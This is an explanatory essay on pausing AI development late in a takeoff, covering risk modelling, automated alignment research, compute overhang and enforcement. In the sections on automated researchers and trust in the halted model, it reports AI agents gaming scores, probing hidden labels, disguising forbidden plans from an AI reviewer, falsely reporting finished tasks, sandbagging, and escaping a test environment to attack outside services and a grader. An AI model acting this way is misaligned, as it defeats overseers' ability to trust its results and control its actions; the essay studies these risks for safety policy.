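The AI Futures Project offered its figures of 18 months, 75% and 40% "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Its 40% was also an estimate for a different policy, in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. The project favours that policy partly because it would slow development late in takeoff, when AI can help most. Gan treats the same 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the very start. If most of the reduction in risk would come from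 the late months, his model overstates the value of the early ones, and its result favouring an early pause comes partly from how he built it.

Many people also think that catastrophe is much less likely than 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. With lower estimates, a pause has less benefit but stops helping at the same point, because the hazard ahead and the hazard during a pause are smaller by the same factor. If full speed carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, the opening 12-month pause would cut it to about 4%, and a month of ordinary pause would still stop reducing risk at month 15.9.

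The closing date depends little on how productive safety research is, provided that the danger at full speed is the same. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the date moves only from month 15.9 to about month 13.2, though each month of delay before then reduces risk far less. Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months moves the date to about month 33.6, which is still within the last two and a half months of the takeoff.

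The split between state and step hazard matters more. Gan assumes, without any measurement, that each makes up half of the danger at full speed. If all the danger were state hazard, which comes from using the current model, an ordinary pause would stop reducing risk at about month 14.8. If it were all step hazard, which comes from advancing to stronger models, standing still would add no risk, and a pause would reduce risk no matter how late it began.

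Finally, the main scenario includes no danger after takeoff. Gan's reason is that a top-expert-dominating AI that is still under control might help align its successors. If it doesn't, a company that hurries through the last months still faces danger afterward. If a quarter of the total hazard comes after the takeoff period, an ordinary pause reduces risk until about month 16.4.

Gan also considers a version in which the final model stays just as dangerous after takeoff until further safety research makes it safer. His equations then imply that a pause with ordinary safety effort reduces risk at any point before the end, because what researchers learn also lowers risk in the years that follow. An all-inference pause would still do harm near the end, because researchers learn only half as fast while the dangerous model stays in use.

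## Whether automated researchers can do the alignment work during the pause

The value of a month of delay depends on how much safety research gets done in it, and the main argument for pausing late is that AI would do most of that research. In 2026, Claude agents outscored human researchers on several alignment problems, but a computer could score all of them. The most important question at the end of a pause is whether the next model is safe to build, and no automatic score exists for that.

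### The case for automated alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, makes the fullest case for automating alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He argues that few people can do alignment research and they work slowly, so if AI speeds up only capability research, there will not be enough time for alignment. Carlsmith proposes aiming first for an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be easier than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could have aligned a superintelligence unaided, they could do it with this AI's help, probably much faster.

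In a later essay on slowing AI development, Carlsmith applies this to pauses. He doubts that a halt could last for decades, partly because governments would struggle to monitor algorithmic research in rival countries. He thinks a halt of a few years is possible, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research anyway. Human researchers might well not finish the work in that time, so he considers the key goal of a halt to be making room for alignment work, including automated work. The rules would then have to leave safety researchers enough compute to run capable models in large numbers, which a strict pause on all inference would not do.

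Amodei makes a slightly different argument when he calls current models a "gold mine" of insight for alignment. He values the models as things to study, so his argument would hold even if AI turned out to be bad at research. *Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic about AI as a researcher. It describes a human-level automated alignment researcher as "in sight" because, during 2025, Claude took over writing almost all the research code, reading most of the transcripts, and running many of the standard experiments. These tasks make up much of the labour of research, but they involve little of the work of deciding what to research.

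### The weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic's figure of 97% against 23% comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They chose the problem of how a weak model can train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher labeled the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learned from those labels.

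The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours. They chose their own ideas, trained models, shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server, which returned a score but kept the correct labels hidden. They reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods.

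The people and the agents had similar amounts of calendar time, but the agents had far more working time. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had. The people were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked, so some of their 0.97 probably comes from picking answers that happened to do well on that particular test.

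The agents did come up with real ideas, though. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.75, trained the student only on the half of the examples where the teacher's labels best fitted the student's own internal representation of the data. The agents did much better when people gave each of them a different, vague starting direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. They did worse when they were given a prescribed workflow.

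The results carried over unevenly to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so Anthropic may never have tested the 0.97 method at that scale. The researchers suspect their implementation was too simple.

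The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some uncovered hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified these entries, but whenever they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

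### Repairing known failures

The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was closer to practical safety work. Claude Opus 4.8 agents were asked to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. To try an idea, they could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program then scored the result on three to five tests.

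Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They helped with almost every fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average human proposal closed 20%. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. On problems like these, AI seems to need people more to define the test than to supply ideas.

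The repairs may have harmed other abilities. A check rejected any method that clearly did so, but it could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Another test resembles what a company might do during a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

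That result is impressive, but it is a limited guide to a pause for three reasons. First, Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same audit that produced the 65% figure. Second, the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. Third, the stronger model already existed. During a pause on training, there may be no stronger model to test a fix on. Researchers would then have to guess whether a method that works on the existing model will work on its successor, and the weak result on Sonnet 4 suggests that such guesses can be wrong.

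A pause could allow a lot of this kind of research without reserving much compute for training. The agents tried 1,601 methods at half an hour each, or about 800 chip-hours of training, which sixteen chips could finish in about two days. That doesn't count the compute that runs the agents and the tests. Another version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The evidence fits that title better, because it shows that agents can repair faults that people have already identified and know how to measure.

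### Errors that reviewers miss

Before ending a pause, a developer has to judge whether the next model will covertly pursue goals of its own. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could lead the developer to get this judgement badly wrong, even if the AI doing the research is not trying to sabotage anything.

Researchers can't safely deploy a powerful model to find out whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far it applies to the powerful one. People often get such judgments wrong. If developers train automated researchers on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that people don't notice. Automated researchers may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For instance,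 an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is being tested for scheming.

Combining many results is also hard. Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each had a 20% chance of missing a real problem. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 1 in 10 million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten would miss it is still 20%. Copies of the same AI have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so a thousand studies by those copies may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent studies.

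Current models give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of attempts. People can still catch most errors like these, but this will get harder as the work becomes more complex.

Carlsmith replies that automated researchers could start with experiments, which make up much of alignment research and are easier to check, since people have a good record of judging experimental science. They could do a huge amount of this work and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest, including the conceptual arguments that people find hardest to assess. He adds that the same difficulties will slow the automation of other valuable work, so companies have commercial reasons to solve them. Wen and colleagues similarly hope that, if weak supervision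 could train strong models reliably, people could use it to train AI to judge work that nobody can score. Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress towards that so far.

A pause would help with part of this problem. AI can produce research faster than people can read it, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to skim. During a pause, reviewers could read more carefully and repeat important experiments. But if everyone shares a mistaken assumption about how stronger models behave, extra reading may not expose it, because the evidence would come from the next model, after the pause.

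### Leaks into capability research

An AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, and probably by more. Capability researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and try again, while many alignment questions have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues expect testing to be slow even for faults that people can measure. The harder ones may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment takes much longer. Narayanan and two co-authors see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

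This objection is stronger against a slowdown than against a full pause, because alignment research does not have to outpace capability research that has stopped. The difference in speed still matters during a pause because some capability research would continue outside the halted companies, and some might continue inside them under the name of safety.

Alignment research is hard to separate from capabilities research. A method that gets a strong model's full ability out of poor labels would help a company train models on any task that is difficult to grade. Anthropic has published the software that its agents used to repair faults, and the agents' cycle of proposing, training and scoring would presumably work just as well with a capability test in place of a safety test.

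The think tank IFP proposes a form of "pacing" in which companies would have incentives to shift chips and staff from the riskiest work to safety research or to serving customers once automated research crosses a danger threshold. But when OpenAI restricted work on Astra, most of the freed chips went to its other models. A regulator would have to check how the compute was used and not rely on a label such as "safety".

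The AI Futures Project's rule that research using compute reserved for safety must be published is meant to remove the advantage of mislabelling other work as safety research. The rule would suit experiments on small public models. Anthropic, for example, released the code and data for its weak-to-strong study. It would work less well for the most informative tests, which are run on commercial models.

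Publication also helps developers who have not paused. Carlsmith worries that sharing research could leak sensitive methods to rival states and secret projects, though he thinks safety results would be easier to share than the details a regulator needs to approve a new model. Developers can also train on a published test, which makes it much less useful, so a publication rule would work better if auditors could keep some test questions secret. Some people would ban ordinary alignment research during a pause for fear of leaks. Carlsmith thinks this would waste a halt that probably can't last long.

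### Trust in the halted model

A pause leaves companies with the models they already have, which may not be trustworthy researchers. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei says they also tried to hack the program that graded them. Anthropic and AISI have reported similar but less serious incidents. OpenAI has since shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after disappointing results on alignment tests, and in October it disclosed further cases of agents misbehaving.

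A model that attacks its grader to get a better score is badly suited to safety research, where a convincing false result can be worse than no result. This is true even though none of this evidence proves that the models had hidden long-term goals.

In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues found a milder form of misbehaviour, cheating, in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In two thirds of those cases, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery". In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that had to approve it. No such attempt became a reported result. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not. The true rate could be higher, since Opus 4.8 did both the research and the checking.

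A company can work with an AI it doesn't fully trust. In the same experiment, agents had to describe each method before seeing any results, another program compared the description with the code, and the operating system kept some test data out of the agents' reach. During a pause, a company could also give safety work to an older model it understands better. Sonnet 5's success with a slightly stronger model suggests that the work need not suffer much if the older model is only a little behind. It would suffer more if the last trustworthy model were several generations old.

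These precautions might not stop a model that deliberately works against its developers. Carlsmith points out that such a model could sabotage its research or secretly hold back its best work. Many plans for automated alignment rely on each generation of AI to help establish that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues note that this approach fails if the first model is already scheming.

In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, calls doing the science during a pause a "pipe dream", partly because antra thinks a halt would make AI systems adversarial towards people, which might be very hard to reverse. This is speculation from an informal chat, and the incidents of 2026 happened without any pause.

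### How many years alignment needs

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI's help on safety research. He calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous".

They are partly applying different standards, and a large reduction in risk is easier to achieve than high confidence that superintelligence will be safe. But Amodei wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small", so they also disagree about how hard the problem is.

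A simple calculation shows how much depends on the work that AI cannot speed up. Suppose alignment would take human researchers 20 years, and AI does 95% of the work 50 times faster. The whole job then takes about 1.4 years:

20 × (0.05 + 0.95/50) ≈ 1.4

If AI can speed up only 80% of the work, the job takes 4.3 years, and it would take at least four however fast the AI was. So someone who expects a few hard questions to need slow human judgement can reasonably ask for a pause of several years, however many automated researchers are available. The 2026 experiments do not show how much of the work AI can speed up, because the researchers chose problems that AI could work on with little human judgement.

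Findings about the halted model may also apply poorly to its successors. Carlsmith does not assume that one pause would solve the problem permanently, and he prefers repeated halts. Developers would stop at each stage, gather evidence about the next small step, and continue only if they met the standard for that step.

He also offers a rule for when to stop waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks research could easily achieve that for some years, though maybe not for decades.

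Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour an international ban, doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment. They would use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith expects biological methods of doing that to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks a pause is likely to last.

### How to measure progress

Nobody yet knows how much a month of automated research would lower the danger of later models, and a PGR of 0.97 on one task is not enough to estimate this. A useful test needs problems that are hard to judge but have known answers.

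Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to test automated alignment research. Researchers could give AI agents the notes and code from the first part of a finished project the AI has never seen, then compare what the agents do next with what the human team did. They could give non-experts a difficult problem and AI assistance, then ask experts whether the answer is right. Or one team could have an AI plant errors in a collection of safety papers, and another team, with its own AI help, could try to find them. The share of errors the second team misses would show how far reviewers can trust automated research.

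Anthropic's AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with deliberately implanted hidden behaviours, could support a more direct test. Teams with and without automated researchers could spend a month trying to find and repair these behaviours. The organisers would count the behaviours found, the successful repairs and the models that each team wrongly declared safe. The last count matters most, because a false assurance could lead a developer to end a pause too early.

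To estimate the value of a pause, researchers would also have to test whether a month's work on one model makes the next one safer. They could train two versions of the next model, one with the month's new methods and one without, and compare serious failures on tests that the automated researchers had never seen. If the version with the new methods had about 8% fewer failures, that would match the monthly rate that Gan assumes, provided that failures in tests rise and fall with the chance of catastrophe. That is a big assumption, but a measured 8% would still be better evidence than the guesses now in use. Companies would have to run this comparison before a pause, while they are still training new models.

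## What happens to speed when the pause ends

Chip factories keep working during a pause, and data centres under construction keep opening. A company that stops capability research for a year may therefore restart with several times as many chips as before, and with automated researchers ready to use them. This stored-up capacity is called a compute overhang. It could make development after the pause faster, and perhaps more dangerous, than it would have been without the pause.

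### The conditions for a jump

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a cap on training compute leads to a later jump only if two conditions hold. First, the cap must end suddenly, or companies must find a way around it. Second, companies must be able to catch up with where they would have been without the cap. If a government raises the cap gradually, or if progress resumes at its old rate, there is no jump.

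A pause could end suddenly if the law behind it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's progress repeals it. Treaties can also end abruptly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that was suspended in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine and expired in 2026.

Catching up is harder to predict. AI Impacts thinks companies would partly catch up, but does not know how far. Companies learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a company that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Progress also brings in money, staff and data, and a company that pauses gets less of each.

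Some of these obstacles would be smaller after a late pause. Under an all-inference rule, a company would keep earning money from its existing models. Its automated researchers could quickly work through a backlog of untested ideas once they had chips for experiments. A company should therefore catch up more fully after a late pause than it would have after a pause in 2023, although nobody has measured how much more.

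In Gan's model, a year's pause quadruples compute, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research restarts at twice the speed it had when the company stopped. If the pause began at Automated Coder, the rest of takeoff takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so the year's pause delays the finish by only 5.2 months. If the pause began at month 12 of takeoff, the remaining six months of development take about 3.3 months.

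### A pause that teaches nothing

To isolate the effect of this extra speed, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. Even then, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%.

During the pause, the company spends an extra year with its current model. That model is fairly safe, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 12 × 0.00235, or about 0.028, to total hazard. After the pause, the company moves through every later level of capability faster than it would have at full speed. It therefore spends less time with each of the more dangerous models, which lowers total hazard by 0.201. On net, total hazard falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

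The pause reduces total danger only because later models are much more dangerous than the first one. If every model were equally dangerous in use, the pause would add 5.2 months of danger.

A later pause means waiting with a more dangerous model. A pause starting at month 12.8 adds as much hazard during the wait as it removes afterwards, about 0.27 each. From then on, a pause raises risk if researchers learn nothing during it. By Gan's equations, a 12-month pause starting at month 15 would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 83%. If takeoff lasts 36 months, the benefit of pausing at the start shrinks to 2.3 percentage points, and pausing without learning anything begins to raise risk at month 30.

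### When speed itself is dangerous

The benefit of a pause that produces no new knowledge depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard, the danger of each advance to a stronger model, is proportional to speed. If a company advances twice as fast, the danger from advancing is twice as high each month but lasts half as long, so the total is the same. Going faster then adds no danger, and it shortens the time spent with dangerous models.

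If danger rises more steeply than speed, catching up after a pause could add risk, a worry Gan credits to *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. If the monthly step hazard grows with the square of speed, and takeoff without a pause still carries a 75% risk, then under Gan's equations the initial pause raises the chance of catastrophe to about 78%. The pause stops reducing risk once the hazard grows faster than roughly the 1.6th power of speed.

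Nobody knows the right power, but there are reasons to think it is above 1. Testing a model, reading the results and deciding how to respond take time, and a company that advances twice as fast has half as long for this work at each level. AI Impacts adds that smoother progress gives governments and auditors a better chance to prepare. Bostrom lists an overhang of compute or algorithms among the ways a pause could backfire, partly because the world would have had less chance to adapt to weaker AI.

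The overhang grows with the length of the pause. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to hold back software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than if there had been no agreement, and a year of development would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and a year of development would take less than a day.

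The figure for 2040 stretches a rule about tenfold changes to cover a 10,000-fold change. Experiments and training runs also have to finish before their results can be used, and there is a limit to how much more chips can shorten them. Gan's square-root rule gives a 10-fold speed-up for 2033 instead of 25-fold. For a one-year pause in which compute quadruples, the two rules give similar results, and research would be 2 to 2.6 times faster.

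How much the overhang matters also depends on how dangerous AI development would be without a pause. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the accumulated chips could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

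### Resuming at the old pace

A company does not have to use all its new chips for capability research. After a year's pause, it can follow its original path by spending one eighth of its compute on that research instead of the usual half, as in Gan's plan for keeping the strict risk limit. Every milestone then arrives exactly a year late, and the three eighths this frees can go to safety research or serving customers.

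The table compares this with restarting at full speed. It gives the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at or near the start of takeoff, according to Gan's results and equations.

| After the pause | Safety research achieves nothing | Safety research works as Gan assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of compute for capability research | 70% | 20% |
| Original pace, with spare compute for customers | 76% | 15% |

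If safety research works, the original pace is safer, because it gives the company more time to learn before it reaches its most dangerous models. If the research fails, the company is better off moving quickly past the dangerous levels, as long as the danger of each step doesn't grow faster than the speed does. The original pace seems the better choice, since anyone who expected safety research to fail would have little reason to pause for it.

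Putting the spare compute into safety work lowers the risk further. Gan also works out a version in which customers lose far less than under the strict plan. The company stops for 7.5 months and puts all its compute into safety research. It then resumes its original path with 21% of compute for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2% under the strict plan. Customers lose about half of the service's value over the first two years, but about 4% over five years.

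After the pause, it would be hard to keep development to its old pace. A company that used all its chips would finish takeoff nearly seven months earlier than one that didn't, which matters a great deal if a rival is about a year from catching up. Ideas would also accumulate during the pause. If better methods spread from outside the halted companies, a company using an eighth of the compute would progress faster than it originally would have, and regulators would have to lower that share to compensate.

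### A staged restart

Regulators could lift a pause in stages. The AI Futures Project would replace a full halt with its minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, and later perhaps with its risk limit for each company. The government would measure the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. Companies might make their models underperform on the tests, but the project thinks auditors could catch this by training the models on AI research tasks to reveal what they can really do.

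A limit set as a fixed percentage of compute gets looser as chips accumulate. The project's example leaves 5% of compute for capability research. Under Gan's square-root rule, a company that restarted with 5% after a one-year pause would begin at about 63% of its original pace. After a two-year pause, matching the original pace would take about 3% of compute, so the same 5% would let the company go about 26% faster than its original pace. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute, raised on a published schedule, would avoid this problem.

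In *AI 2040*, the two countries set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, companies resume training stronger models in the early 2030s, in data centres that both governments monitor. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top human geniuses, and spend roughly the next ten years using it to work on alignment and other problems. A jump requires the pause to end suddenly, and raising the ceiling gradually avoids that as long as the agreement holds.

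*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor compute and threaten each other's chips, but says almost nothing about how they would make decisions. This gap is serious in a staged restart because each time the ceiling rises, governments have to agree that the last stage was safe enough, and a government that is behind may want to move sooner.

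A ceiling also leaves the overhang in place. Chips keep accumulating while it is in force, so the jump would be larger if the agreement broke down in its tenth year than in its first.

### Fewer chips

Limiting chip production stops the overhang from growing. AI Impacts similarly argues that policies that raise the cost of compute hold back AI without letting companies catch up quickly later.

In Gan's model, a year's freeze on new chips gives the same 15% chance of catastrophe as resuming at the original pace, even if the company immediately returns to using half its compute for capability research. A freeze therefore protects against a company that would otherwise rush. But it leaves no spare compute for customers or extra safety work, and it rules out the very low risk that a company could achieve by using new chips well. After a one-year pause, rushing adds only 5 percentage points to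 the risk in Gan's model, so a freeze on chip production may not be worthwhile. The case for a freeze is much stronger if the pause lasts for years or if fast progress is especially dangerous.

AI chip production would be fairly easy to control. Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places under their influence. But a country that limited its own supply while its rival kept building would lose part of its lead, so a production limit suits an international pause better than a domestic one.

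Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting AI improve slowly through better software, the reverse of the approach in *AI 2040*, mainly because this choice would be easier to undo. Governments that start by limiting chips can allow more later, but if they start by building vast data centres, they would have to destroy valuable property to change course.

The case against is also strong. A very large model can reason in readable text, while a smaller model might match it only by reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can follow. Software also leaks more easily than hardware, so better software could help secret projects. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall.

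### Destroying the chips if the agreement fails

*AI 2040* accepts a large overhang and tries to make it unusable if the agreement fails. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each country keeps nearly all its data centres where the other can destroy them. In the version Forethought describes, American data centres are in Mongolia and Chinese ones are in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If China caught the United States secretly restarting development, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

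The plan would require quick detection and destruction, because the overhang makes a secret restart fast. It would also become more complicated if a third power caught up. For example, if some of Europe's data centres were within reach of China but not of the United States, the United States would have to rely on its rival to destroy them.

Forethought worries most about whether a country would carry out its threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would protect the cheater, because a country that attacked would expect to lose its own data centres. It might do better to join the race. In *AI 2040*, both countries also keep some chips in storage, safe from attack, in proportion to what they owned before the agreement. If all the other chips were destroyed, China would go from having about half as much compute as America to about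 a tenth as much.

The destruction would also have to go far beyond data centres. If chip factories survived, the cheater could soon replace what it had lost, and by the late 2030s in the scenario, robots could rebuild even destroyed factories. Forethought concludes that both countries would have to be ready to destroy most of the physical economy, and doubts that they would do it. It suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could be ruinous, and an agreement meant to keep AI under control would put AI in charge of weapons.

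The AI Futures Project considers destroying compute less important for a pause within one country, which it expects to gain a year or so at most. Compute might grow fourfold in that time, rather than 100-fold, and limiting research compute after the restart could prevent most of the jump.

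## Whether a late pause can be started and kept

A late pause has to begin when AI companies have the most to lose by stopping. For it to last much longer than a year, the United States and China both have to keep to it. Chips would accumulate during that time, so each month anyone who cheated could make progress faster.

### What stopping late costs a company

An AI that can do most skilled work is worth far more than one that mainly writes code, so the companies that own it will have more money for lobbying and more to lose from a halt. AI companies have already made large financial commitments. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those agreements run for years, and a pause would presumably not cancel them.

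Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay on slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting a company in Anthropic's position set the pace of AI development. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to tell investors about a $30 trillion market.

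Whether a pause can be started and kept depends partly on its type. A rule that allowed AI companies to use their compute only for inference would let them keep earning revenue from existing models but prevent them from training new ones, even though their investors have paid for growth.

A company that stops alone also gives up its position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leaders who increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but feel unable to slow down alone. Continuing might cause a catastrophe, but stopping will certainly cost money and may hand the lead to someone less careful. Few executives will judge the danger objectively in those circumstances. That is a serious problem for what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", where a careful company gets ahead and then uses its lead to work on safety, because the people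 who must decide to do this have the most reason to delay it.

Better AI also makes a pause harder to enforce, since more people can do frontier research with a rented model. And AI that replaces human labour cheaply could change politics and the economy so much that a plan made today would no longer suit them.

Job losses could create more demand for a halt than any argument about losing control of AI, because much of the public already dislikes AI and would like it less if it took their jobs. But people angry about jobs may not ask for the kind of pause that safety researchers want. An all-inference rule, under which every chip would serve customers, could speed up the replacement of workers. IFP worries that a backlash would instead produce a crude policy, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

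### What company employees have asked for

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter warns that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories want the ability to slow down but leave open when to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

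IFP examined the claims behind the letter and found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence of how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. It still recommends preparing, partly because policy rushed through during a crisis could be worse. Its 23 proposals include a model data centre where outsiders can verify what the chips are doing, and at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

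### What outsiders can see

If a capability is supposed to trigger the pause, someone outside the company has to know when a model has it. The public usually learns about a model at its release, when the company's staff may already have been using it for months. Company and outside measurements can also disagree. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August.

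The main proposed remedy is embedded evaluators, outside experts with lasting access much like an employee's. Amodei proposes that they check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

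How much auditors learn depends on the access they get. The AI Futures Project describes levels of access ranging from asking a company set questions, to having a company laptop, to directly measuring how the company uses its chips, for instance by tapping the data centre's network. Companies will worry that auditors could leak their secrets. Having AI do part of the auditing could reduce that risk, because a company can wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards.

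With evaluators, outsiders would hear about a dangerous model sooner. But the evaluators might disagree about what they had found, since even METR could say no more than "plausible" about Anthropic's July models. The AI Futures Project fears that AI will pass more dangerous milestones before there is a consensus that Automated Coder has arrived. It adds that a government that plans to wait for that consensus may change its mind.

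### The time lost in deciding

On Gan's full-speed path, the capability index reaches one half at month 15.1 and the end of its range at month 18. Suppose evaluators raise the alarm at the halfway point, and the government takes three months to consult experts, draft an order and defend it in court. By then AI has covered the remaining half of the range and beats top human experts at virtually everything. In the first three months of takeoff, AI would have covered only about 4% of the range.

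Under Gan's formula, doubling the length of takeoff to 36 months extends the second half from about 2.9 months to 4.1, which gives the government only about five more weeks.

In Gan's main scenario, a pause with ordinary safety effort reduces risk only if it starts by month 15.9. A government that needs three months to start a pause therefore has to begin by month 12.9, when the leading model is only about a third of the way up the index and the evidence is much weaker than it would be two months later.

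In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that AI took four years, the length of one US presidential term, to go from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Governments can sometimes move faster. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. When officials found abilities in GPT-5.6 similar to those of the Anthropic models, OpenAI had to postpone its general release and limit who could use it. So the US government can hold back a model that alarms it. But these measures restricted access to finished models, and stopping research inside a company is a bigger step.

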